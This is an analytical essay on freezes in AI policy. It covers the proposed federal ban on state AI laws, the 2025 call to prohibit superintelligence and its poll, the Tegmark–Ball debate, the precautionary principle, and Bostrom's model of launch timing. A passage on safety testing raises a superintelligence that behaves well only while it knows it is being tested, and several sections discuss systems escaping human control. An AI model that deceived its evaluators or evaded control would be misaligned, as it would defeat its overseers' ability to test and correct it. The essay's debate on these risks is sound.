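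Congress moved towards a narrower kind of preemption. In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Unlike the 2025 ban, it would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would block new state obligations on developers only for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which state laws would survive if they were more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast reports that the two are rewriting the bill along these lines for the House that Democrats will control from January.

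### What each side thought it was preserving

Supporters of the 2025 ban said that the national market had flourished under light regulation and that the states now endangered it. In a speech, Cruz cited the light-touch internet policy of Bill Clinton's administration as a model, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*. The committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support for Commerce Committee's AI* contains many endorsements, including one from Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, which said the ban "hits pause on that chaos". An association of start-ups wrote that following different rules in each state had become a complete barrier to entry for small companies.

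Much of the predicted chaos had not yet happened. In mid-2025 Colorado's law hadn't taken effect, and several of California's most demanding rules were due to start in 2026. Supporters compared the ban with a future in which states kept adding rules, just as opponents of the pause compared it with a future in which companies kept improving their models. The supporters' forecast was reasonable, since state legislatures were passing AI laws quickly. But the ban would also have stopped enforcement of laws already in force, so it would not have preserved the law as it was.

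In 1998, a year after Clinton's internet framework, Congress barred states for three years from imposing new taxes on internet access. States that already taxed it could continue, so that moratorium, unlike the 2025 proposal, did freeze the law as it stood. Congress extended it several times and made it permanent in 2016, which is a reason to doubt that a "temporary" ban on state AI laws would have ended on time.

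Opponents considered states' power to legislate the status quo. In a letter of 27 June, seventeen Republican Governors (2025) supported the rest of the budget bill but rejected a provision that "takes away states' powers to protect our citizens". They cited state laws such as Utah's requirement that businesses disclose when someone is interacting with AI. More than 260 state legislators wrote that the ban would "freeze policy innovation" when experiments were most needed.

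But states have always held this power subject to Congress, which can override them on interstate commerce. A federal ban would have been as ordinary a use of the Constitution as the state laws it blocked, so opponents couldn't show that it was wrong just by pointing out that states normally legislate. Their better argument was that the House bill blocked state laws without offering any federal rules in their place. Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce told the House hearing that Europe would never let its member states regulate AI by themselves. That is largely true, but the European Union restrains its members through a detailed AI law of its own.

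### How the ban compares with the 2023 pause

| | The pause letter | The House ban |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Training models more powerful than GPT-4 | Enforcing state and local AI laws |
| What can continue | Use of existing models, other AI research, lawmaking | AI development, federal lawmaking, state criminal law |
| Who has to hold back | AI laboratories everywhere | State and local governments in the US |
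| How long | At least six months | Ten years |
| What ends it | Six months passing, or confidence that new models are safe | Ten years passing, or a new act of Congress |
| Who loses if it is a mistake | People who would have benefited from better models sooner, and the leading companies | People whom the state laws would have protected |
| What nobody can get back afterwards | Lost time, including for patients waiting for treatments | Injuries and losses suffered in the meantime |

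The letter would have given governments and laboratories time to write rules before AI advanced further, whereas the ban would have stopped states regulating AI for ten years while it continued to advance. If the danger comes from AI getting ahead of the law, a pause reduces it and a ban increases it, unless Congress passes rules of its own. The Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, wanted the ban in order to give Congress "the space to establish a rational, unified national framework". But the bill set no deadline for such a framework, and companies that were doing well without rules would have had little reason to press for one.

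Evidence plays a different role in each proposal. On the stricter reading of the letter, training stays paused until someone shows that it is safe, so the pause could last indefinitely if nobody can. Under the ban, new evidence would not have changed what states could do. If a model had caused a disaster in 2028, a state could have prosecuted crimes and applied its general laws, but it couldn't have enforced a new civil rule for AI until 2035 unless Congress allowed it.

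Nora Belrose objects that a long pause would deprive researchers of intermediate models. A ten-year ban on enforcement would similarly have deprived state regulators of experience applying modest rules to less capable systems. When the ban ended, they would have had to regulate far more capable AI with no more practice than they had in 2025. This would have mattered less if they could have learned from federal agencies or from Europe.

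In its endorsement, the National Retail Federation accepted that there was "much to learn from the states already regulating AI", but wanted to pause enforcement of existing laws as well as future ones. People can learn something from the text of an unenforced law, but not whether it works or what it costs.

Length is where the two proposals differ most. Ten years is 20 times as long as six months, but the ban could have done far more than 20 times as much damage if it was a mistake. Suppose, as an invented example, that the damage a mistaken freeze does each year doubles annually as AI becomes more important. The total over T years is then proportional to:

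2^T − 1

This is about 0.41 for six months and 1,023 for ten years, or nearly 2,500 times as much. The same calculation would apply to a ten-year pause on training, because the benefits people missed would grow too. Someone who accepted the letter and rejected the ban might have thought that nobody should freeze anything about AI for ten years. Dario Amodei, who did not sign the letter, made roughly this objection to the ban in the New York Times in June 2025, arguing that AI was moving too fast for such a long moratorium. Asking someone whether they would accept a six-month ban on enforcing state laws is a way to test whether length is really their reason.

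The distinction between a request and a law is not sharp here. The letter had no legal force, but it called for a compulsory government moratorium if its request failed. Cruz's side called the Senate version voluntary, although a state might have lost hundreds of millions of dollars by refusing. The House version was compulsory, since it provided that no state "may enforce" the laws it covered. Even so, Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, told a hearing that the federal government was only asking states to pause enforcement.

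### People who wanted one freeze and not the other

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who signed it, both opposed the ban on state laws. In 2023, Adam Thierer of R Street argued against pausing AI development. He proposed a "learning period" moratorium on AI regulation in 2024, and testified for the House ban the day before it passed.

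None of them needs to appeal to the status quo to be consistent. Thierer's presumption in favour of experiment explains why he is willing to restrain governments and reluctant to restrain companies. His argument about trial and error is harder to limit to companies, because people should also learn something from 50 states trying different laws. Thierer can answer that a state's AI law affects companies and customers far beyond its borders, including people who never voted for the experiment. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to an AI company whose model could harm people who never agreed to use it.

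Supporters of a pause can point out that a legislature can repeal a bad AI law, as Colorado did with most of its own within two years, but nobody may be able to recall a system that has escaped human control. This difference justifies pausing the most powerful models while letting states legislate. It gives the institute a good reason to defend laws like California's requirement that major developers explain how they will limit catastrophic risks. It applies less to state laws on deepfakes or hiring software, which supporters would have to defend on other grounds.

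Obernolte told the House hearing that state legislatures "feel a creative ownership over their frameworks", and that their resistance had stopped Congress from passing a national privacy law. If he is right, early state laws can be hard to replace even when most people would prefer a single national one. Colorado's retreat is evidence against him, but the state was under pressure from lawsuits and a hostile federal government, and another state might have resisted that pressure.

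The governors cared most about who should decide how to regulate AI. Greg Gianforte of Montana signed their letter ten weeks after signing his state's *Right to compute* law. He could consistently want light regulation and want Montana to choose it. The view that states should decide doesn't imply any position on pausing AI, and most of the governors had never taken a prominent position on the 2023 letter.

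Trahan offers a different principle, that Congress may displace state rules if it puts adequate ones in their place. In May 2025 she objected to giving technology companies "blanket immunity", but a year later she co-wrote a bill that would preempt some state laws and, in exchange, impose federal duties on the companies. Blackburn said something close to this when she abandoned the deal with Cruz. The same principle could support a pause on training if somebody writes the safety rules before the pause ends.

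General appeals to patience can't justify supporting only one of the freezes. Heather told the House hearing that lawmakers should not be "in a rush to regulate", because the rules had to be right, and asked for a "time out". A supporter of the pause could have said the same in 2023, with "build" in place of "regulate". Heather would have to show that hasty laws do more lasting damage than hasty AI development to justify applying this argument only to laws, and anyone who applies it only to AI would have to show the reverse.

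## The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until it is shown to be safe

Less than four months after the Senate removed the ban on state AI laws from the budget bill, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on building superintelligence. Its 2023 letter had left unclear who would have to make the case when a pause ended. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the new one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence in full. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and once the idea has "strong public buy-in".

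The institute launched the statement on 22 October 2025, as Bloomberg reported that day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Early signatories included Prince Harry, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon. More than 15,000 people had signed by that evening, according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later reported more than 50,000 signatures, and by June 2026 the institute's list of open letters showed 134,015. Congress has not passed such a prohibition.

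### What builders would have to show

Under the prohibition the statement calls for, superintelligence would stay forbidden unless it was shown to be safe. Developers would have to persuade both scientists and the public, while opponents would not have to do anything to keep the ban in place.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, said that this was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. His description fits the first condition better than the second, because a company can work towards a safety requirement but can't make the public want its product. The words "not lifted before" also make the two conditions necessary but not sufficient, so a government could keep the prohibition even after builders had met both.

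The first condition is about what builders will do as well as what they could do. Scientists might agree that a control method works but doubt that every company would use it properly, so evidence about the method would not be enough to meet the condition.

The podcaster Liron Shapira hosted a debate on the statement, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, in which Tegmark, the institute's president, explained what kind of evidence he had in mind. A company would give independent experts a quantitative account of its system's harms and benefits, much as a drug company does after a clinical trial. Tegmark said he would be happy to start with one light requirement, a good quantitative case that the system wouldn't overthrow the US government.

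His opponent was Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Shapira asked both men how likely a catastrophe was without further regulation. Ball put the chance of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people at about 0.01 per cent. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90 per cent. They were answering slightly different questions, but that explains little of the gap. In the earlier invented example, where continuing AI development was worth 100 − 600p, Ball's figure makes it worth almost +100 and Tegmark's makes it worth less than −440.

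If disagreements like this persist, the prohibition could outlast the danger. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think expert consensus on AI risk is unlikely because the two camps differ in their basic assumptions. But they also think research can help establish whether there is any real risk of catastrophic misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues goals its makers didn't intend. If research settled that question, much of the disagreement might end.

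Public buy-in is even harder to define. The statement doesn't specify which country's public has to agree, or how large a majority would count as strong. Tegmark acknowledged in the debate that the signatories had different objections. Mullen saw loss of control as a threat to national security. Bannon worried that workers would come to depend on handouts, and religious leaders worried that superintelligence would harm human dignity. Proof that people could control a superintelligence might satisfy Mullen but not the others.

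### What the poll asked

The institute also released a poll. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes an online survey of 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, weighted to match the population, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". It told them that companies intended to build such systems, that supporters expected enormous benefits and that critics warned of extreme risks. On how superhuman AI should be developed, they divided roughly as follows:

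| Position | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Never develop it | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that people can control it and make it safe | 34% |
| Ambiguous | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes | 11% |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% |

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reported that only 5 per cent supported "the status quo of fast, unregulated development", meaning the people who wanted development as quickly as possible. Another 11 per cent were content with "normal business processes", which seems a better description of how American companies were developing AI in October 2025. Bryson Gillette's own report doesn't use the term "status quo" and counts both groups, 16 per cent in all, as supporting continued development under current conditions. Tegmark claimed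 that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but that figure includes the 11 per cent and people who weren't sure.

The leading advocates of a prohibition adopted the trajectory baseline in their publicity, but not in the poll. That doesn't mean they conceded the presumption to AI companies, because the institute mentioned the status quo to argue that the public had never accepted it. The prohibition rests on the present-state baseline, a world without superintelligence. An advocate can consistently use both baselines if it is clear which one is supposed to need justifying.

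Other answers suggest that many respondents had no firm view about who should bear the burden of proof. About 73 per cent supported slow, heavily regulated development, and about as many supported regulating AI like pharmaceuticals. Regulating it like software came third, ahead of an immediate pause at 64 per cent. At least 37 per cent must therefore have supported both the pharmaceutical and software approaches (73 + 64 − 100 = 37). Since American law has opposite defaults for drugs and software, these respondents either had in mind stricter rules for software than current law or liked the idea of regulation in general.

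Opposition was higher among respondents who knew more about AI. Of those who scored highest on a quiz about what AI could do, 72 per cent wanted superhuman AI never to be developed, or only after it was proven safe, compared with 49 per cent of the lowest scorers. But 52 per cent of respondents who worked in AI supported unrestricted development. Overall, 67 per cent of respondents thought superhuman AI would be developed, and 23 per cent thought something would prevent it.

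In February 2026 the institute polled 1,004 likely voters for the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), asking them to choose between pairs of opposing statements. More than eight in ten favoured human oversight and rejected "fast-and-loose development", though few people would defend development described that way.

### Irreversibility, consent and who has the evidence

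The main argument for putting the burden of proof on builders is that people could not learn from a mistake that caused human extinction. In the debate, Tegmark accepted that people usually make technologies safer after accidents, as they did with cars by adding seat belts and traffic lights. But he argued that this stops working once a technology is so powerful that even one mistake is too many, which is why nobody is allowed to buy a hydrogen bomb and pay for the damage later. Ball conceded that lawsuits would not help after extinction.

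Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make a much stronger claim in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, they think we don't know how to give advanced AI aims that match human interests, so if anyone built a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, it would kill everyone. *Contra Collier on IABIED* summarizes their proposal as an immediate worldwide halt to large-scale AI development, with treaties and monitored computing hardware.

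One image in the book doesn't depend on that certainty. Transformer's *Book Review* quotes it: AI companies are climbing a ladder in the dark, and each rung brings five times as much money as the one below, except the top one, which explodes and kills everyone. Nobody knows which rung is the top. Suppose a company counts only money and treats the explosion as a return of zero. If q is the chance that the next rung is the last, and the company now has $50 billion, it will climb whenever:

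(1 − q) × 250 > 50

That holds for any q below 80 per cent. Real executives also want to stay alive, but the example shows that a company's financial incentives could conflict badly with everyone else's interests. That is a reason not to let the company judge for itself whether the next rung is safe.

Yudkowsky and Soares gave up the advantage of the presumption, or in Whately's image marched out of the fortress, by predicting that everyone will die. That prediction invited the reply, in Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, that an extraordinary claim "requires extraordinary evidence". Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, similarly treats gaps in their argument as a weakness. The statement asserts much less, since its supporters need to show only a serious possibility of disaster. Under their rule, unsettled questions count against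 the builders. In *Book Review*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes a position in between. He says the book's claim is probably true and that this makes it unwise to build superintelligence under current conditions.

The lack of consent is a separate argument for prohibition, because it would matter even if the risk were small. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained that nobody developing these systems "has been asking humanity if this is OK". Nobody can refuse to be exposed to a superintelligence that escapes control, so Feinberg's presumption of liberty does little to justify building one.

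But consent is also a difficult standard for the statement's own supporters. The institute surveyed 2,000 Americans, not people worldwide. Public buy-in would mean the agreement of a large majority, not the consent of each person at risk, and 30 per cent of respondents said superhuman AI should never be developed. If every individual had to consent, no major technology could pass. The second condition is better read as a demand for a democratic decision. Ball has doubts about that too, and pointed out in the debate that America's founders distrusted raw democratic impulses and made new laws hard to pass.

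The last argument is that builders have the models, and the data and money to study them. Tegmark added that requiring companies to demonstrate safety would change how they spend that money. He estimated that leading AI companies devote about 1 per cent of their budgets to safety, while drug companies spend far more on trials because a successful trial lets them sell the drug. He said that safety researchers at a drug company help it get ahead of its competitors and are not seen as complainers.

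Builders' better access to the evidence clearly supports requiring them to produce it. It gives less support to ruling against them whenever the evidence is inconclusive, because a company can have a model without understanding it. Tegmark said that companies might release something disastrous because they didn't realise what it would do. Such a company can hand over everything it has and still be unable to show whether its system is safe.

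### Objections to putting the burden on builders

Ball argued that regulators don't normally ask anyone to prove a negative. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, requires positive claims about an aeroplane's parts, such as that a turbine is made of a particular material that meets a particular standard, rather than proof that the aeroplane will never crash. Tegmark answered that regulators can set an overall limit, for instance on failures per flight hour, and let companies decide how to meet it. Ball doubted that anyone could write an equivalent limit for a system that people can use for almost anything.

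A limit on failures is also hard to verify by testing. If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that p is below one in 10,000, a company needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. That is feasible for some software, but the calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use and that a failure does no lasting damage. Neither is safe to assume of a superintelligence, especially one that behaves well only while it knows it is being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception "a mere engineering problem", and expect advances in AI to make it easier to detect as well. They may be right about ordinary models, but engineers usually solve problems by trial and error, which is unsafe when a failure could do lasting damage.

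Ball then argued that researchers have to build at least large parts of a superintelligence and study them under tight controls to find out whether it is safe, because thinking about it isn't enough. A prohibition on development might therefore prevent them from gathering the evidence needed to lift it. An exception for approved research would solve this but give the approved group a monopoly, perhaps as part of a global government cartel, which Ball also considers dangerous.

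He had first raised a more basic objection, that a law would have to define superintelligence. He described a future "GPT-7" that solves mathematical problems people have failed to solve for centuries and is better than anyone at legal reasoning and programming. It might be useful and harmless, but a ban would cover it under many definitions. The institute's own definitions vary. Its press release refers to AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, and the poll to "virtually all". That difference could decide whether GPT-7 was legal. Narayanan and Kapoor would drop the word "superintelligence". They think what matters is how much power people give AI systems, however capable the systems are.

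Tegmark replied that the statement was vague on purpose. People agreed that child pornography should be illegal before experts settled the details, and he hoped for a similar consensus here. He also said a law needn't mention superintelligence, because it could list unacceptable harms, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons, and require companies to show that their systems wouldn't cause them. This answers the problem of definition well, but it changes the proposal. A company could get permission from a regulator without a vote or poll, and rules about harm might apply to models far weaker than a superintelligence. Ball noticed that Tegmark was now defending a licensing system and had said little in support of the statement itself.

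Ball worried that under licensing the list of harms would grow. He imagined the Supreme Court justices voting on whether each new model was likely to take over the world. He wouldn't support such a law, but its results wouldn't trouble him much, because he expected the justices to clear GPT-7 unanimously. He then imagined a board of union representatives and other interested groups deciding whether the model might eliminate jobs, and thought they might well block it. Developers need approval before release in both cases, but they have to rule out different harms. A burden of proof limited to catastrophe would therefore answer much of Ball's objection, if politicians kept it that narrow.

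Enforcement raises other dangers. Ball's worst fear was a tyranny in which a small group controls the most powerful AI and most people have little say over their lives, and he thought licensing made this more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the knowledge to build capable models is already widespread and that training keeps getting cheaper, so limits on who may build them would require ever harsher measures. They would rather governments invest in resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, for example by securing hospitals' computers and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Their critics at the AI Futures Project, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, expect AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become capable enough to make such reasoning irrelevant.

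Resilience is attractive for most of the risks that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, and many of their measures would be worthwhile whatever happens. But humanity can't recover from extinction, so resilience helps against it only by stopping the chain of events early. The fear of tyranny applies to both sides, since a company that won an unregulated race to superintelligence could also gain enormous power.

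In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan later proposed three signs that a government intervention is extraordinary and needs stronger justification. It acts on harm that hasn't happened yet, restricts people who wouldn't be directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. A prohibition on superintelligence clearly shows the first sign. The second applies when the danger is a terrorist misusing a company's model, but much less when the danger is the model itself escaping control. The third would be absent if Congress passed the prohibition as an ordinary law. By this test, the statement's prohibition is easier to justify than an emergency order against models that criminals might misuse.

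Delay also does harm. Most seriously, people may die whom better AI would have saved. Tegmark's answer was to keep developing specialised tools, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, and to take perhaps 20 years over superintelligence instead of three. How much harm a prohibition would do therefore depends on how many of the benefits need a general system, and on whether general systems could be legally distinguished from specialised tools.

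### The precautionary principle

Ball described Tegmark's proposal as an application of the precautionary principle. The name covers two different rules. The weak version appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. It doesn't say who has to prove what. Ball could accept this version, since he supports screening DNA orders without waiting for someone to make a weapon with AI.

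The strong version of the precautionary principle forbids an activity that might cause serious harm until its proponents show that it is safe. The 1998 Wingspread Statement, from a group of scientists and activists, takes roughly this view and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The call to prohibit superintelligence applies the strong version to one technology and adds a democratic condition.

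Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. A country that rejects nuclear power because of possible accidents may burn more coal, which also kills people. Both options might cause serious harm and nobody can prove either safe, so the principle rules out both. For AI, it would forbid building superintelligence because that might cause extinction, and forbid prohibiting it because a prohibition might lead to tyranny or leave diseases untreated.

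According to Sunstein, people rarely notice this, partly because they weigh losses more heavily than gains. They measure both from the existing state of affairs, so they notice a new danger more readily than a benefit they never receive. The strong principle then seems to give clear advice, but the advice comes from the baseline, as it did in the earlier example with doubled losses.

Sunstein suggested keeping a version of precaution for catastrophes, especially those to which people can't assign probabilities, while taking account of what the precautions cost and what new dangers they create. Supporters of the statement can use this version to set aside the ordinary costs of delay, such as lost profits and slower growth. They must still make the harder comparison between extinction and a lasting tyranny. Tegmark seemed to recognise that both belong in the discussion of catastrophe. When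 Shapira defined catastrophe as something close to extinction, Tegmark asked whether "a permanent 1984" would count.

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner set out when it is reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, whatever the probabilities. People must have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that estimates of AI risk have no sound basis supports the first condition, although they use it to argue against basing restrictions on those estimates. Extinction plainly meets the third condition. The second has the weakest support in the case of AI, because someone with a fatal illness cares a great deal about a cure that AI might make possible, and because the cautious option guarantees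 nothing if a badly enforced prohibition could itself end in catastrophe.

A limited principle also needs some test of which catastrophes are plausible, or anyone could stop a project by inventing one. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show this. They compare it with an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. More measurements later resolved the uncertainty. But the comparison supports the other side equally well, because astronomers could measure the asteroid's path without bringing it any closer, whereas researchers may have to build much of a superintelligence to find out whether it is dangerous.

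## Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence with risky surgery

Supporters of a prohibition on superintelligence generally treat waiting as the safe choice. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who devised the reversal test with Toby Ord, disagrees. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that "the baseline is not safe" because about 170,000 people die every day. He asks when people alive today should want superintelligence to arrive if they care only about how long and how well they will live. A post on the blog Marginal Revolution, *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), drew attention to the paper in February.

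### A healthy person or a dying patient

Critics of AI development, including Stuart Russell, have compared it to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. Roulette and surgery both carry a risk of sudden death, but someone who refuses to play roulette goes home healthy, while the patient who refuses surgery will probably die within months.

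One formula covers both cases. Let L₀ be a person's life expectancy if they decline the gamble, L₁ their life expectancy if they take it and survive, and x the chance that it kills them. The gamble raises their life expectancy if (1 − x)L₁ > L₀, which is the same as:

x < 1 − L₀/L₁

Surviving Russian roulette adds no years to a player's life, so L₁ equals L₀ and no risk of death is worth taking. If a patient has six months to live and could expect ten years after a successful operation, surgery raises their life expectancy as long as the risk of dying from it is below 95 per cent.

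Bostrom assumes that the average person alive today has 40 years left. He also assumes that after a successful launch of superintelligence, medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year. People would then live about 1,400 years on average. On these assumptions, launching superintelligence would raise life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone is below 97 per cent.

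A healthy 33-year-old resembles the dying patient only because the 40 years they have left are so few compared with the 1,400 they could expect with superintelligence. If superintelligence raised their remaining life expectancy to only 60 years, Bostrom's threshold would fall from 97 to 33 per cent.

The calculation doesn't depend on either comparison, because it weighs expected years of life and the baseline cancels out. Even someone who measured gains and losses from the 40 years they now expect, and gave losses double weight, would accept any risk below 94 per cent. The comparison with surgery matters more for readers who distrust the calculation, because it encourages them to think of an ordinary lifespan as a fatal illness.

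Bostrom later stressed that he had shown only that life expectancy would rise at any risk below 97 per cent, and had not called a risk that high acceptable. He also concedes that few people would flip a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. Some of his later models therefore give each extra year less weight than the one before.

### How long to wait

A heart patient might postpone surgery until a better surgeon is available, at the risk of dying first. Bostrom models the same choice for superintelligence with four quantities:

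- m₀, the annual death rate before launch, is 1/40, or 2.5 per cent.
- m₁, the annual death rate after a successful launch, is 1/1,400.
- p₀ is the chance that launching today would kill everyone.
- g is the fraction by which safety research reduces that chance each year.

If r = −ln(1 − g), life expectancy with a launch after t years is:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

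The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living until the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. E(t) is highest when:

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If this gives a negative number, people should launch at once. With a 20 per cent risk today and safety research that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is about eight months. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers:

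| Change to the example | Best wait |
|---|---|
| None | 8 months |
| People value each later year 3 per cent less than the year before | 2.6 years |
| The risk today is 50 per cent | 9.4 years |
| Other medicine raises life expectancy without superintelligence to 100 years | 8.6 years |
| Success raises life expectancy to only 60 years | 10.8 years |
| The death rate before launch is the world's actual current rate | 11.3 years |

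Bostrom gives the first three results, and the others follow from his formula. The last one shows that the model overestimates deaths during a short delay, because it spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive today will die decades from now. A death rate of 2.5 per cent would mean about 200 million deaths a year, but 170,000 a day is only about 62 million a year. A wait of 11.3 years is probably too long, because today's population would die at a rising rate as it aged, but the correction clearly supports waiting for years rather than months.

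Even on Bostrom's own assumptions, it matters little whether the launch comes after exactly eight months. Launching at once gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years, and waiting eight months adds less than a year. Waiting three years would shorten life expectancy by about eight years compared with the best date, but it would reduce the risk at launch from 19 per cent to under 15 per cent.

The best launch date also varies from person to person. At a starting risk of 50 per cent, the formula gives an optimal wait of about four months for someone with ten years left to live and almost 13 years for someone with 60. Bostrom accepts that old, sick and poor people should generally want an earlier launch, and he thinks giving priority to the worst off would favour one. But a superintelligence launched for the sake of old people would endanger young people too, whereas a surgeon can operate on one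 patient without endangering others.

In a more elaborate model, safety research is most productive just after developers can build the dangerous system, because researchers can then study the system itself. Bostrom therefore advises developers to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, the present course leads to a launch in five years and the risk today is 20 per cent. The best plan is to launch 3.7 years sooner. Bostrom thus doesn't assume that the present pace is best, so he passes his own reversal test.

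Bostrom does not endorse any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It could come too early and discredit later pauses, move the work into military programmes, or become a permanent ban. He is most favourable to a pause in which the leading company uses up its own lead, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up.

### Future generations, consent and other cures

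Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, although much of his earlier work stressed the enormous number of people who might live in the future. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, objected that by the same reasoning every previous generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he was exploring one moral view that might form part of a better one, and that voters and governments also give little weight to people not yet conceived. Habryka answered that practically any politician would think it catastrophic if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive lived happily.

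Another commenter cited a study by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, in which most people did not think human extinction was uniquely bad when asked directly. But people were more likely to think so when the researchers prompted them to consider the long-term consequences. Many people seem to care about future generations but not to have thought much about how that should affect a decision like this one.

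Even a small concern for future generations makes the wait much longer. One commenter supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone born later. On that assumption, in the example with a 20 per cent risk, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years, and people can still expect to live 1,008 years. The chance of catastrophe at launch falls from 19 to about 6 per cent.

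The surgery comparison also raises the question of consent, because surgeons normally need the patient's consent however good the odds are. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit complained that Bostrom had left out the patient's preferences. Bostrom answered that the patient would presumably make the final decision and that his analysis could help inform it. That is a good answer for an ordinary patient, who risks only their own life. With superintelligence, people who accepted the operation would also impose it on everyone who refused.

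The mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *Full speed ahead!* that developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He also accuses Bostrom of arguing for haste while remaining able to say that he had only explored one moral view. This is partly unfair, since Bostrom states that limit openly and repeats it in his conclusions. But there he also calls surgery the "appropriate analogy" without restricting that claim to people who share the moral view.

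Other commenters thought he had neglected ways to save lives without superintelligence, such as longevity medicine, specialised AI tools and preserving people at very low temperatures until doctors can revive them. Bostrom models a fall in death rates from other causes but doesn't estimate how likely it is. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer, but noted that it has been slow. If people could live for 100 more years without superintelligence, the best wait in the example would be 8.6 years, so the missing estimate could matter more than most of the refinements he includes.

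The average also does not show who benefits. One commenter feared that only a rich minority would receive the new treatments. If 1 per cent of people could live for 1,400 years and the rest still had 40, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 53.6 years. By Bostrom's test, launching would raise the average at any risk below 25 per cent, and 99 per cent of people would bear that risk without gaining any years.

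### Which of the choices is doing harm

Bostrom counts a death from AI the same as a death from disease. Many people think it is worse to kill someone than to let them die, and the experiments on omission bias show how readily they judge this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* points out that if killing is no worse than letting die, there should be an outcry over the failure of people in rich countries to prevent millions of children dying from malnutrition and measles.

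Anyone who relies on the distinction between doing and allowing harm has to explain what counts as doing harm. In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing*, the philosopher Fiona Woollard surveys several answers, including those of Philippa Foot, Warren Quinn and Jeff McMahan.

Foot held that people do harm when they start or sustain the sequence of events that leads to it. They allow harm when they fail to stop a sequence already under way, or when they remove something that was holding it back. In her view, rescuers hurrying to save five people may leave a sixth to die elsewhere, but may not run over someone trapped on the road.

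For Quinn, what matters is whether a person's most direct contribution to the harm is an action or a failure to act. He adds that a person can also do harm through an object's action. Suppose a train is running by itself towards five people who need rescue, and someone is trapped on the track ahead. If the driver leaves the brake alone because he wants the train to keep going, Quinn holds that he has done harm through the train's action, even though he did not move.

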